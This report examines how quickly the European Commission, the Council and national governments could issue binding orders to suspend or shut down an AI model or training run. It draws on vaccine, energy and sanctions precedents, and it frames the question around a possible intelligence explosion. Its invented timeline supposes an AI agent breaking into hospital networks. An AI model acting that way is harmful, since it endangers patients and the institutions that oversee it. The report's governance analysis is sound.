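# Speed of EU and national emergency action to stop an AI project

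## Who can give emergency orders in the EU, and how speed is measured

The 27 member states of the European Union (EU) have given some of their powers to common institutions and kept the rest. An urgent order to stop an AI project in Europe could therefore come from the European Commission, which is the EU's executive body; from the Council, where ministers of the 27 governments vote; or from a single national government or regulator acting alone. Their procedures take very different amounts of time. Past emergencies, such as those over vaccines and gas supplies, give some idea of how quickly each could issue a stop order, meaning any binding order to suspend, withdraw or shut down an AI model, a service or a training run.

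Most product recalls can wait a week, but this section measures emergency action on AI in days or hours because an intelligence explosion is possible. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, with each generation building a better successor in less time. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is one way takeoff could happen quickly, but takeoff could also be slow. Forecasts of its length range from days to decades, so a two-month procedure might be fast enough or too slow to help.

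### What each institution does in an emergency

The EU has no general emergency power. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, it may act only within the competences that the member states have conferred on it. The states keep all other powers. Article 4 lists maintaining law and order among these, along with national security, which "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Within the EU's rules on justice and home affairs, Article 72 of its other main treaty, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, also protects the states' responsibility for internal security. The police who could enter a data centre and the courts that could issue the warrant are therefore national.

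This division slows Brussels down. Before officials can draft an emergency measure, they have to find a treaty article or an existing law that permits it. *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union*, a legal study of the treaties' crisis clauses, treats that choice as crucial because it determines both the procedure and the measures available. Bellenghi (2025), in *Neither Normalcy nor Crisis*, counts ten treaty articles among these clauses, with triggers as varied as "difficulties", "exceptional occurrences" and "sudden crisis", and finds no common definition of an emergency. Bellenghi worries that this vagueness could be abused, but it can also help officials act quickly. The EU's Court of Justice overturns the institutions' judgement that there is an emergency only if they have made a manifest error, so officials with a plausible clause need not wait until the facts are beyond dispute.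 The European Parliament proposed a state-of-emergency clause in November 2023, but Bellenghi considers treaty change "a chimera" in present politics.

Once officials have found a legal basis for an emergency measure, the Commission proposes it, the Council adopts it, and the Commission usually carries it out. The Parliament ordinarily legislates jointly with the Council, but in an emergency the other institutions may only inform it, consult it or leave it out, depending on the legal basis.

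The European Council is a different body from the Council. It consists of the heads of state or government, its own president and the president of the Commission, and it normally decides by consensus. The treaty bars it from legislating, but in a large crisis ministers tend to wait for their leaders, so a summit can break a deadlock in one night or add a step. *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* describes how, during the refugee crisis of 2015, the leaders agreed to relocate 40,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece and then urged the Council to adopt the formal decision.

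The Council usually decides by qualified majority. At least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour. According to the Council's guide, *Qualified majority*, an abstention counts as a vote against. Opponents can therefore block a measure with 13 states, or with as few as four if those four represent more than 35% of the population. One reluctant government cannot block a measure alone, so the chair does not have to spend time persuading it.

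### Five kinds of act, from slowest to fastest

Ordinary legislation is the slowest route. The Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text in up to three rounds, called readings. Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi (2025) compiled a dataset of 1,154 Council decisions from 2010 to 2021 for *Essays on legislative decision-making in the European Union*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University. The 968 proposals with usable dates took an average of 586 days from adoption by the Commission to signature by the Parliament and the Council. The average was 502 days for proposals that passed at first reading and 1,055 days for those that needed a second. Regulations, which apply directly across the EU, averaged 555 days, and directives, which set goals and leave the means to each state, averaged 759.

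That average runs from the Commission's finished text to signature, so it excludes both the drafting beforehand and the wait for legal force afterwards. It covers urgent and non-urgent acts on all subjects, but leaves out acts that the Parliament does not sign, including the Council's emergency regulations. It is a good baseline for how the EU makes law in normal times, but would be far too pessimistic as a prediction for an emergency.

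Even the ordinary route can go faster under pressure. Lawmakers faced a deadline of 2 August 2026 for the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. That is 231 days later, well under half the average but still more than seven months. The AI Act itself went from a first draft in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024.

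The Council can adopt emergency regulations without the Parliament, mainly under Article 122, which covers emergency economic measures proposed by the Commission. *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* presents the loss of democratic control as the drawback. The Commission need not send the proposal to national parliaments, and ministers may deliberate in private. Skipping each of these steps removes a possible delay. The regulation then needs only one proposal and one vote, but 15 governments must still support it.

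The Commission can act without a vote of ministers by adopting an implementing act, which is binding. It cannot give itself the power to do this; a legislative act has to grant that power first, according to *Non-legislative acts*, an official EUR-Lex explainer. Parliament and the Council have therefore, in effect, already spent their 586 days passing that legislative act.

Even then, a committee of national representatives normally sees the draft. Under *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011*, the committee meets no sooner than 14 days after receiving it, except in duly justified cases. The chair can instead ask for written opinions and count silence as consent, but any member can normally insist on a meeting. For more important acts, the Commission cannot adopt a draft that a qualified majority votes against, but it may take the draft to an appeal committee, which ordinarily meets between 14 days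 and six weeks later and has two months to give its opinion.

Article 8 of the same regulation lets the Commission adopt an act before consulting the committee, if the underlying law allows it and the urgency is imperative. The act applies immediately, normally for no more than six months. The Commission must submit it to the committee within 14 days and, where the stricter procedure applies, repeal it at once if the committee rejects it. A reference to Article 8 in an EU law can therefore speed up emergency action by weeks, but legislators decide whether to include one years before they know what the emergency will be.

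National governments have emergency powers that the Commission lacks. Bellenghi describes two types of national emergency rule, and a country may have either or both. One is the state of emergency, which gives the executive exceptional powers for a set time. The other lets the government issue individual measures with the force of law, as under Article 77 of the Italian constitution, Article 86 of the Spanish and Article 44 of the Greek. These measures are typically decree-laws, which a cabinet can adopt at a single meeting. They bind immediately but need parliamentary approval afterwards. The conditions for using emergency powers are broad and usually depend on how urgent the threat is. Estonia's emergency law, for instance, covers the interruption of a vital service that endangers many people's lives or health, which would probably include an AI system disabling hospitals.

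A regulator's order needs the fewest people. The authority applies existing law to one named company, and the decision may rest with its board or even its head. If it would be dangerous to wait for the investigation to finish, the authority may be able to impose an interim measure, a temporary order to prevent serious harm. But a regulator can act only within its remit. A data protection authority, for example, can act only on data protection grounds, generally within its own country, and a dangerous model may not break any rule it enforces.

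This ranking is based on how many parties have to agree, and the actual order can differ. An immediately applicable Commission act with the right legal basis could easily take effect before a decree-law delayed by disagreement within a governing coalition.

### The four clocks

Comparing how quickly these bodies act also requires measuring the same stages for each. Any emergency has four consecutive stages: from the event to awareness, from awareness to decision, from decision to legal force, and from legal force to compliance.

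Suppose an AI agent on sale in the EU starts breaking into hospital networks, and the Commission has the power to order its withdrawal and does so.

| Date | What happens | Clock | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March 2027 | The break-ins begin | | |
| Tuesday 9 March | Commission officials learn of them | Event to awareness | 8 days |
| Thursday 11 March | The Commission adopts an order to withdraw the agent | Awareness to decision | 2 days |
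| Friday 12 March | The provider receives the order | Decision to legal force | 1 day |
| Monday 22 March | The provider disconnects the last European customer | Legal force to compliance | 10 days |

A Commission spokesperson could truthfully say the institution acted in two days, while a lawyer counting until the order became binding would say three. The provider would say it complied within ten days of receiving the order, and the hospitals would say the whole process took three weeks. Comparing one body's two days with another body's three weeks does not show which is faster.

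The 586-day average covers only part of the second clock. Official records are generally best for the middle of the sequence, because institutions date and publish their acts. It is harder to find out when someone in authority first understood the problem and when the last machine stopped.

The third clock depends heavily on the form of the act. Under Article 297 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016), a regulation enters into force on the date it specifies or, if it specifies none, on the twentieth day after publication. A decision addressed to a named party takes effect when that party receives notice of it. If the Commission in the invented case had published a general regulation on 12 March without specifying a date, it would have entered into force on 1 April. Actual delays can be longer. The Council gave the Digital Omnibus its final approval on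 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Signature and publication took place within those 28 days, and everyone involved was paying attention to the timing.

The fourth clock involves the member states even when the order comes from the EU. Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes them responsible for the national measures needed to carry out binding EU acts. If a company ignores an order and its computers have to be physically disconnected, a national official will do it.

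The second clock stops when the body with the power to adopt the act adopts it, which can be days or weeks after a press conference announces it. A minister who tells reporters that the government "will ban" a service has not yet banned it, and a summit declaration places no duty on a company. An announcement may still have an effect, because a provider that expects an order may withdraw its model before the order exists. Compliance then comes before legal force, and the fourth clock gives a negative time. This is a success for public safety, but it mainly shows that the company was willing to cooperate and is weak evidence of how fast the authorities could have compelled an unwilling one.

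### What a stop order could target

"Stopping an AI project" can mean withdrawing a model from sale in Europe, halting training inside the EU, or halting training outside it. The authority that can do one of these fastest may have no power to do another. For example, if a company sells one model in Europe while training the next on computers in Finland and Texas, withdrawing the first model from sale doesn't stop the training in either place.

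The EU can act most easily against a model offered on its market, because it already has a law and a supervisor for such models. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider has its offices. The Act uses this term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind Claude, GPT and Gemini. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises their providers.

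By contrast, a national government is much better placed than the EU to act against a training run on computers in its territory. The same article excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. It also excludes AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Act may therefore not regulate anything a company does while training an unreleased model. But the company's computers have a physical address and an electricity supply, in a country with its own police and emergency laws.

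A project run from outside the EU is the hardest to stop. European authorities can deny it customers in the EU, and the AI Act covers foreign providers of AI systems whose output people use in the Union, but neither of these shuts down the computers. Under Article 30 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU's foreign policy chief must convene an extraordinary Council meeting within 48 hours when a case requires a rapid decision, and sooner in an emergency. That deadline covers only convening the meeting. Most foreign policy decisions then need unanimity, and even a unanimous Council would have to persuade or pressure the government of the country where the computers are.

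## The Commission acting alone: the vaccine export authorisation of January 2021

In January 2021 the Commission learned that a vaccine maker would miss its deliveries to the EU. Eight days later it had a regulation in force that allowed authorities to block vaccine exports from any member state. No minister voted on the regulation and the European Parliament had no part in it. The Commission could move this fast because legislators had given it the necessary power years before, but in its hurry it made a serious mistake.

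### From shortfall to law in eight days

On Friday 22 January AstraZeneca told the Commission that deliveries of its Covid-19 vaccine would fall 60% short by the end of March. Health Policy Watch's *EU Protests AstraZeneca Vaccine Delays* attributed the shortfall to a manufacturing problem at a plant in Belgium. Over the weekend Stella Kyriakides, the commissioner for health, wrote to the company to ask which doses it had made, where, and who had received them. She called the answers unsatisfactory on Monday 25 January, in *Press statement by Commissioner Kyriakides on vaccine deliveries*. The same day she proposed an "export transparency mechanism" to the 27 governments, which would require vaccine makers to give early notice of exports but would not let anyone stop a shipment.

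The member states' ambassadors discussed the plan on Wednesday. France and Germany wanted the power to keep vaccines in the EU, according to diplomats cited in The Irish Times' *How European Commission made blunder of Northern Ireland protocol*. The draft then changed from requiring notification of exports to requiring permission for them.

Officials were still exchanging drafts on the morning of Friday 29 January. They then emailed the text to senior colleagues, waited about half an hour for objections, and published it online as adopted "in principle". A clause about Northern Ireland caused an immediate uproar, and the Commission removed it overnight. The final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/111* (2021), bears Friday's date, but the Commission formally adopted it on Saturday 30 January. Late on Friday, the *Commission statement on the vaccine export authorisation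 scheme* (2021) still described adoption as due "tomorrow". The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal and entered into force on Saturday. The drafters worked so hastily that its preamble and final article give different dates for its entry into force.

| Clock | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to awareness | Production problem in Belgium, date unknown | AstraZeneca's notice, 22 January | Unknown, possibly weeks |
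| Awareness to decision | AstraZeneca's notice, 22 January | Formal adoption, 30 January | 8 days |
| Decision to legal force | Formal adoption, 30 January | Publication, 30 January | Less than a day |
| Legal force to compliance | Publication, 30 January | No single date | 31 days to the first refusal |

The longest delay may be hidden in the first row. AstraZeneca was reportedly two months behind schedule with its European doses, and the Commission found out only when the company told it. The regulation partly addressed this by requiring manufacturers to hand over their export data for the previous three months, so officials could see where earlier doses had gone.

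Formal procedure took up very little of the eight days. Most of the time went on questioning the company and settling what kind of measure the governments wanted. The Commission needed only three days, counting from Wednesday's meeting, when France and Germany backed the idea of an export permit. If the outline of a measure had already been agreed, the Commission could probably have acted within a day or two of AstraZeneca's notice.

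The Commission's questions and answers of 29 January, available as EUbusiness' *Transparency and authorisation mechanism for exports of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), mention that Belgium had already notified its own emergency measure. The Commission strongly discouraged other countries from doing the same. A few days later, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, defended the EU's slow vaccine purchases to a German newspaper. The Irish Post's *EU Commission President Ursula von der Leyen concedes Europe "not where it…* quotes her as calling a single country "a speedboat" and the EU "more like a tanker".

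### The power that was already there

The regulation rested on Article 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2015/479* (2015), which the Parliament and the Council had adopted almost six years earlier. Article 5 lets the Commission require an authorisation for exports of a product if there is, or may soon be, a critical shortage of essential goods and the EU's interests call for immediate intervention. In urgent cases, the Commission can use Article 8 of Regulation 182/2011 to adopt the measure before the committee of national representatives sees it. The Commission can act on its own initiative, as it did here, or at the request of a member state, in which case it must decide within five working days.

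The 2015 regulation covers all industrial and agricultural products, and the only goods it lists by name are petroleum products such as crude oil and propane. It could therefore apply to a vaccine that did not exist when legislators passed it. Officials could also copy a similar scheme that the Commission had run for protective equipment in spring 2020.

The Commission acted alone legally, but less so politically. It did not have to consult the member states formally, but it had put the idea to them on Monday and heard from their ambassadors on Wednesday. If France and Germany had opposed export controls, the Commission would have had the same legal power but would probably have been much less willing to use it.

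The main legal limit on the power is how long an urgent measure can last. A measure under Article 5 lapses after six weeks unless the Commission adopts a longer one under Article 6, which has to go through the national committee in the ordinary way. The Commission did this on 11 March with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/442* (2021), which took effect on 13 March, as the six weeks ran out. The new regulation kept the same division of work between the Commission and the national authorities.

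Less than two weeks later the Commission used the urgency procedure again. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/521* (2021), adopted on 24 March and in force on 26 March, made exports harder to approve. National authorities now had to consider whether the destination country restricted its own vaccine exports to the EU, how many of its people had received a vaccine and how badly the virus was spreading there. The Commission also suspended exemptions for countries such as Switzerland, Norway and Israel, because its data suggested that companies might be routing vaccines through exempt countries. It again switched to the ordinary procedure just before the deadline, with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/734* (2021) on 5 May.

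The controls lasted eleven months, until the end of 2021. A six-week limit therefore does little to weaken an emergency power of this kind, as long as the national committee accepts the Commission's action. The Commission can act at once and use the six weeks for the slower procedure.

### The Article 16 mistake

The clause that caused the uproar concerned the Northern Ireland Protocol, part of the agreement on the United Kingdom's departure from the EU. The Protocol keeps the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland free of customs checks, so a company might have sent vaccines across it and on to Great Britain without applying for an export permit. To close this gap, the draft invoked Article 16 of the Protocol, a safeguard clause that lets either side unilaterally suspend parts of the arrangement when serious difficulties arise.

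In practice this could have meant checks on vaccines at the Irish border, which years of negotiation had been meant to prevent. There was also little reason to close the gap. The Institute for Government's *The article 16 vaccine row is over* calls the risk "entirely hypothetical", because Northern Ireland got its vaccines from Great Britain under British contracts.

Many people at the Commission could have spotted the danger. Departments normally comment on each other's drafts through inter-service consultation, which has a fast-track version for urgent cases. According to The Irish Times' *EU's vaccine 'panic' blamed for blunder over NI protocol*, the Commission cut this consultation short and apparently did not consult even Michel Barnier, its chief Brexit negotiator. Mairead McGuinness, the Irish commissioner, said that nobody had told her in advance. The only remaining check was a written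 procedure in which silence counted as consent. Officials, most of them working from home, had about half an hour on a Friday to read a legal text and object.

The urgency procedure also meant that the committee of national representatives did not see the draft beforehand. An Irish official on the committee would surely have recognised Article 16. Three senior diplomats said that member states were neither consulted nor informed, according to The Business Standard's *Ireland says given no forewarning about triggering of Brexit clause*. The British government was not consulted either, although the Protocol required it, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Brexit & Beyond Newsletter*.

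People involved disagree about what went wrong. According to the Oireachtas' *Northern Ireland Protocol (Article 16)* (2021), Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, told a committee of the Irish parliament that he thought trade experts had written a technically thorough text without involving anyone who understood the politics of Northern Ireland. Valdis Dombrovskis, the trade commissioner, told The Irish Times that there had been concerns "from a trade perspective" about unintended consequences, but that public health had overridden them. Dombrovskis had a reason to shift the blame, since a Commission spokesman had named his office as the lead on the regulation. If he was right, though, circulating the draft more widely might not have helped, because the Commission had a warning and went ahead.

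Byrne learned of the clause at 4.30 that afternoon from social media, where reporters had posted screenshots of it. Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, telephoned von der Leyen, and near midnight the Commission announced that it was not triggering Article 16. Maroš Šefčovič, a vice-president of the Commission, later told the Oireachtas (2021) that "in a matter of three hours we got it right". The announcement came about six or seven hours after Byrne learned of the clause, so Šefčovič may have been counting to the moment when the Commission changed its mind. He was right that Article 16 never took effect, because the Commission never formally adopted the version that invoked it.

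The political damage lasted longer. Von der Leyen told the European Parliament on 10 February that she deeply regretted the mistakes, and Byrne was still complaining of "lasting" harm in Northern Ireland. The Commission set up a clearing house to examine any measure affecting the United Kingdom, Ireland or Northern Ireland. This is sensible, but it adds a step to the next urgent measure of that kind. David O'Sullivan, a former secretary-general of the Commission, told The Irish Times that critics often call its procedures ponderous, but that they exist to make sure someone has examined a document from every angle.

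A stop order written in an afternoon could go wrong in a similar way. It might, for example, cut off a model that hospital software depends on, because the official who knew about the hospitals was not on the email list. In 2021 the Commission corrected its mistake within hours because it had published the text, reporters had read it and a prime minister had called to object. If it sent a confidential order to one AI company, far fewer people would be able to notice an error.

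### Who decided on each shipment

The Commission wrote the rules, but national authorities ran the scheme. A manufacturer had to apply in the member state where it made the vaccine. The national authority had two working days to prepare a draft decision, or four in exceptional cases, and emailed the draft to the Commission. If the Commission disagreed, it had one working day to issue an opinion, which the member state had to follow. A complete application could therefore get an answer in about three working days. Many exports needed no permit, including humanitarian deliveries and exports to 92 low- and middle-income countries.

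The regulation applied directly in every member state from 30 January, but it left each state to make the practical arrangements. Ireland's *European Union (COVID-19 Vaccines Export Authorisation) Regulations 2021* (Irish Statute Book, 2021) date from 4 February. They named the responsible minister, gave inspectors the right to enter premises and take records, and set penalties of up to €500,000 or three years in prison. In the five days between the two dates, exporting without a permit was illegal under EU law, but these Irish inspection powers and penalties did not yet exist.

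The first refusal came from Italy. On 24 February the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs received a request from AstraZeneca to send 250,700 doses to Australia, according to the ministry's *Request for authorisation to export COVID-19 vaccines filed by AstraZeneca*. Italy had approved the company's earlier requests, which were for small research samples. On 26 February, at the two-day limit, it sent the Commission a proposal to refuse this one. It argued that Australia was not a vulnerable country, that vaccines were scarce in Italy and the rest of the EU, and that the shipment was large compared with what AstraZeneca had delivered there. The Commission agreed, and Italy notified the company on 2 March.

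The process took six days from request to refusal, including a weekend. The refusal came 31 days after the regulation entered into force, but this does not indicate slow enforcement, since the authorities could not refuse a shipment before a company asked to send it. The doses were still in the EU, and the company needed a permit to export them.

Refusals were rare. By 11 March the authorities had approved 249 requests covering 34,090,267 doses for 31 countries, according to *Commission extends transparency and authorisation mechanism for exports of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Australian shipment equalled about 0.7% of that volume. It remained the only refusal after the Commission tightened the rules, as The Brussels Times' *EU continues to export vaccines, no new refusals* reported. Some companies may have held back requests they expected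 to fail, and these figures would not include them.

The scheme also did not solve the supply problem that had prompted it. The Commission could keep finished vaccines in the EU within days of deciding to, but it could not make factories produce more. DW's *COVID* (2021) reported on 25 February that AstraZeneca would deliver less than half of the doses it had pledged for the first quarter.

### What an AI stop order would have in common

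The vaccine case suggests that the Commission can act in days, but under favourable conditions. The Commission already had the power to act, the goods had to cross a customs border, and national officials could enforce the rule there. An order to stop an AI project would share only some of these advantages.

The Commission can already impose interim measures on general-purpose AI models, so it would not first need legislators' permission to act against one on the EU market. The export power it used in 2021 would be of little help against a dangerous model, because it applies to shortages of essential products. The AI Act may not cover a company training an unreleased model. Stopping that company might first require a new legal power, so the eight-day timeline of January 2021 would be a poor guide to how long action would take.

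The customs border matters even more. Vaccines are physical goods from a limited number of factories, and the regulation named only seven manufacturers or partnerships. A company had to show its permit before customs released the goods, so the vaccines stayed where they were until officials approved the export. An AI model that is already running continues to run until someone switches it off, so delay works against the authorities. People can use the model over the internet without a customs declaration, and a training run need not cross a border.

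Only a few companies can build the most advanced models, which would make an AI order easier to target, much as the short list of vaccine makers did for the export rule. A rule requiring permission before each release would also keep a new model unreleased while the authorities decided, but it would have to be in place before the emergency. Even then, it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. The 2015 regulation has a similar gap, since it exempts goods already on their way to the EU's border, but the gap matters less for vaccines because it covers only a few shipments, which cannot be copied.

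Enforcement would depend on whether the company complied. A cooperative company could withdraw its model on the Commission's order without involving national officials. That could be quicker than the vaccine scheme, in which every decision passed through a national authority. If the company refused, national officials would again have to enforce the order, but they would have far less practice. Customs officers routinely hold back shipments, whereas few police forces have ever had to shut down an AI model against its owner's wishes.

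## The Council acting without Parliament: the 2022 energy regulations and sanctions

When the Commission has no existing power like the one it used for vaccines, it can ask the Council to create new rules under Article 122. The Council adopted five energy regulations this way in the second half of 2022, as Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe. The quickest took 16 days from proposal to adoption, and the slowest took 62. Sanctions can also be fast, even though a single government can veto them. In the first week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council banned two Russian media outlets within two days of the Commission announcing the plan.

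### How an Article 122 regulation comes about

Article 122(1) lets the Council take measures "appropriate to the economic situation", particularly when energy or other products run short. The treaty requires only that the Commission propose a measure and the Council adopt it by qualified majority, according to *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*, Mańko's briefing for the European Parliament. The article's predecessor in the 1957 Treaty of Rome required unanimity.

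Only the Commission can make the proposal, and the treaty sets no minimum time for it. Under rules in place since July 2024, the Parliament invites the Commission's president to explain the choice of Article 122 before the proposal is final. If the president doesn't come, the explanation can follow later, so this causes no delay. A proposal with a large effect on the EU budget can also lead to talks between the Parliament and the Council, which may last two months but can be shorter in urgent cases. An order to stop an AI project would cost the EU budget very little, so it would probably avoid these talks.

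National officials and then the 27 ambassadors review the Commission's text. Under Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council can amend a Commission proposal only unanimously, but the Commission can change its own proposal at any time before the vote. In practice, the ambassadors bargain until the Commission rewrites the text so that a qualified majority will accept it. A government that wants a change therefore has to persuade the Commission, which is usually quicker than persuading 26 other governments. If the Commission refuses, ministers have to accept the original text, agree unanimously on a different one, or adopt nothing.

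Ministers can vote at a meeting or in writing. The country chairing the Council can start a written procedure if all member states agree to use it (Kreilinger 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*). The measure passes as soon as enough governments have replied in favour. The Parliament has no vote. The regulation then appears in the Official Journal, and in emergencies it normally enters into force the next day.

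### The five energy regulations

The table counts the days from each Commission proposal. "Agreement" means the day ministers settled the content, which they still had to adopt formally.

| Regulation | Proposal | Agreement | Adoption | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/1369, reducing gas demand | 20 July 2022 | 26 July (day 6) | 5 August (day 16) | 9 August (day 20) |
| 2022/1854, limiting energy companies' windfall revenues | 14 September 2022 | 30 September (day 16) | 6 October (day 22) | 8 October (day 24) |
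| 2022/2576, buying and sharing gas jointly | 18 October 2022 | 24 November (day 37) | 19 December (day 62) | 30 December (day 73) |
| 2022/2577, speeding up permits for renewable energy | 9 November 2022 | 24 November (day 15) | 22 December (day 43) | 30 December (day 51) |
| 2022/2578, capping gas prices | 22 November 2022 | 19 December (day 27) | 22 December (day 30) | 1 February 2023 (day 71) |

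Adoption took 35 days on average, compared with 586 for ordinary legislation. *Managing Crises, Sharing Power* (Hollander and van Loon, 2026) also finds that the EU adopted its energy rules much faster than its rules for the crisis in which Belarus pushed migrants towards the EU's border. During the migrant crisis, governments went a long time without agreeing on when a country could depart from EU law, and several acted on their own in the meantime.

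The 16 days for the gas demand regulation do not include an earlier delay. In mid-June 2022 Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, cut the flow through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to about 40% of capacity, and the Commission made its proposal five weeks later. The talks then went quickly, partly because the threat was visibly growing. On 25 July Gazprom announced a further cut, to 20%, and ministers reached agreement the next day, with only Hungary opposed.

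The regulation asked each country to use 15% less gas until the end of March 2023. The Commission had wanted the power to make this target compulsory by declaring an alert, but ministers kept that decision for the Council and added exemptions, such as for islands with no gas connection to the rest of the EU. These concessions made a quick agreement possible, but they would have slowed the response to a real shortage, because compulsory cuts would have needed another proposal and another vote. Countries cut their gas use by about 18% without compulsion, helped by high prices and a mild winter. Governments might likewise agree quickly to an emergency law on AI by leaving the stop order to a second vote, which would delay any order.

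Another ten days passed between the ministers' agreement and formal adoption. Legal checks and translation into the EU's 24 official languages typically take up much of this time. Officials could shorten the wait by translating each draft during the negotiations, and a short prohibition would need far less work than a regulation on gas markets.

The regulation proposed in September entered into force two days after adoption, but its limit on electricity producers' revenues did not apply until 1 December, almost eight weeks later.

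### How the gas price cap held up two finished texts

By 24 November 2022 ministers had agreed on the content of two more regulations, one on joint gas purchases and the other on permits for wind and solar projects. They waited almost four weeks to adopt them because governments were still arguing about a cap on gas prices.

Belgium, Greece, Italy and Poland were among the countries that wanted a cap. Germany and the Netherlands feared that sellers would ship their gas elsewhere. Two days before the November meeting, the Commission had proposed a ceiling of €275 per megawatt-hour, which would apply only if prices stayed above it for two weeks. Even the record prices of August 2022 would not have triggered it. Governments that wanted a stricter cap would not let the two easier regulations through first, because they would then have lost their bargaining power.

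Ministers failed to agree again on 13 December and reached agreement on 19 December. The final ceiling was €180, and three days of high prices would trigger it. Hungary voted against, and Austria and the Netherlands abstained. Germany voted in favour after obtaining stronger safeguards and changes to the regulation on permits. The cap took 30 days from proposal to adoption, less time than either of the regulations it delayed. It was never used, because gas prices had fallen far below the ceiling by the time it could apply.

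Under qualified majority voting, one reluctant government can't block a measure, but a larger group can still hold it back to get something else. This delayed the regulation on permits. Ministers agreed on its content in 15 days, one day faster than on the September measure, but did not adopt it until day 43. If the Commission proposed to halt an AI project in a package that also included, say, a fund for European data centres, a dispute over the money could delay the halt.

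The autumn measures also dealt with harder subjects than the one in July. Joint purchasing and price caps benefit some countries at the expense of others, and ministers took 37 days to agree on joint purchasing even before the linkage had any effect. Publication was then delayed over Christmas, and all three regulations appeared in the Official Journal on 29 December, ten days after the Council adopted the first of them.

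### Defence loans and Russian assets in 2025

In 2025 the Council used Article 122 for the first time since 2023, to set up Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which lends member states up to €150 billion to buy military equipment. The Commission proposed it on 19 March, and the Council adopted it 69 days later, on 27 May. It entered into force on 29 May. Thomas's *EU Officials Ignore Legal Warning On Defence Loans* reports that diplomats were still negotiating in early May over whether British and Canadian defence companies could take part. SAFE also went through the budget talks with the Parliament, and the second and last meeting took place on 21 May, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. Those talks may have added some time, but the dispute over foreign companies would probably have delayed adoption nearly as long anyway.

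The measure immobilising the assets of Russia's central bank was much faster. EU sanctions had frozen these assets since 2022, but all 27 governments had to renew the sanctions every six months, and Hungary or Slovakia might have refused. On 3 December 2025 the Commission proposed using Article 122, under which neither country would have a veto, to prohibit any transfer of the assets to Russia. Ambassadors agreed on a revised text and opened a written procedure with a deadline of 12 December, according to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025). The Council adopted the regulation that day, nine days after the proposal. It was published in the Official Journal on 13 December and entered into force on 14 December.

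This measure most resembles a stop order, because it prohibits one kind of transaction by one central bank, and most of the assets are at a single financial institution, Euroclear in Belgium. It was adopted about one day after agreement, compared with ten days in July 2022.

However, the nine days do not show how fast the Council could react to a surprise, because governments had known about these assets for almost four years. Friedrich Merz, Germany's chancellor, publicly argued in September for using them to finance a loan to Ukraine. Officials therefore had plenty of time to consider the legal options before the Commission made its proposal. The assets were also already frozen, so the regulation only had to keep them frozen, whereas a training run would continue during the negotiations.

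Acting quickly may also cause political harm. Kreilinger warns that governments outvoted under Article 122 could retaliate by vetoing other decisions that need unanimity. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the asset measure "unlawful" and said it would cause "irreparable damage" to the EU.

### Sanctions and the ban on RT and Sputnik

Sanctions belong to foreign policy and follow a different procedure. The EU's foreign policy chief normally proposes a decision, which the Council must adopt unanimously. For economic measures, the Council then adopts a regulation by qualified majority that binds companies directly. It must inform the Parliament but does not need its consent. An abstention does not block a unanimous decision, so a government that dislikes a sanction can abstain to avoid being blamed for stopping it.

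Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on Thursday 24 February 2022. On Sunday, Ursula von der Leyen announced that the EU would ban the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The Council adopted the decision and regulation imposing the ban on Tuesday 1 March, and they entered into force when they were published on Wednesday. Adoption came two days after the announcement, and the ban took effect six days after the invasion began.

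Some companies acted before they had to. Meta said on 28 February that it would restrict both outlets in the EU, and YouTube blocked their channels in Europe on 1 March. The time on the fourth clock, from legal force to compliance, was therefore negative here. Internet providers had a harder job because they had to work out which websites to block, and people could still reach RT through new addresses or a virtual private network.

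RT's headquarters in Moscow was outside the Council's jurisdiction, so the ban applied to those who carried its programmes in the EU, including cable companies, satellite operators, internet providers and video platforms. The Council could similarly forbid European cloud companies and app stores to offer a foreign AI model, though the model would keep running abroad.

The ban needed little new law because the Council had already adopted a sanctions regulation in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. In 2022 lawyers only had to add a short article and a list of the outlets. Officials had also spent months preparing sanctions in case Russia invaded, although it is less clear that they had a media ban ready. There is no comparable sanctions regulation to amend for AI, so lawyers would have more to write.

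The heads of state and government had also approved severe sanctions when they met on the evening of the invasion, so the ambassadors already knew what their governments wanted. The same political consensus helped close European airspace to Russian aircraft that weekend.

The narrow target probably mattered at least as much. Three months later the Council banned three more Russian broadcasters under the same procedure, but this took a month, from von der Leyen's presentation of the plan on 4 May to its adoption on 3 June. The ban was part of a package that also included an embargo on Russian oil, which Hungary held up until it secured an exemption for oil arriving by pipeline. No government had a comparable economic interest in protecting RT. The shock of the invasion had also faded somewhat by May, so the oil embargo may not explain the whole difference.

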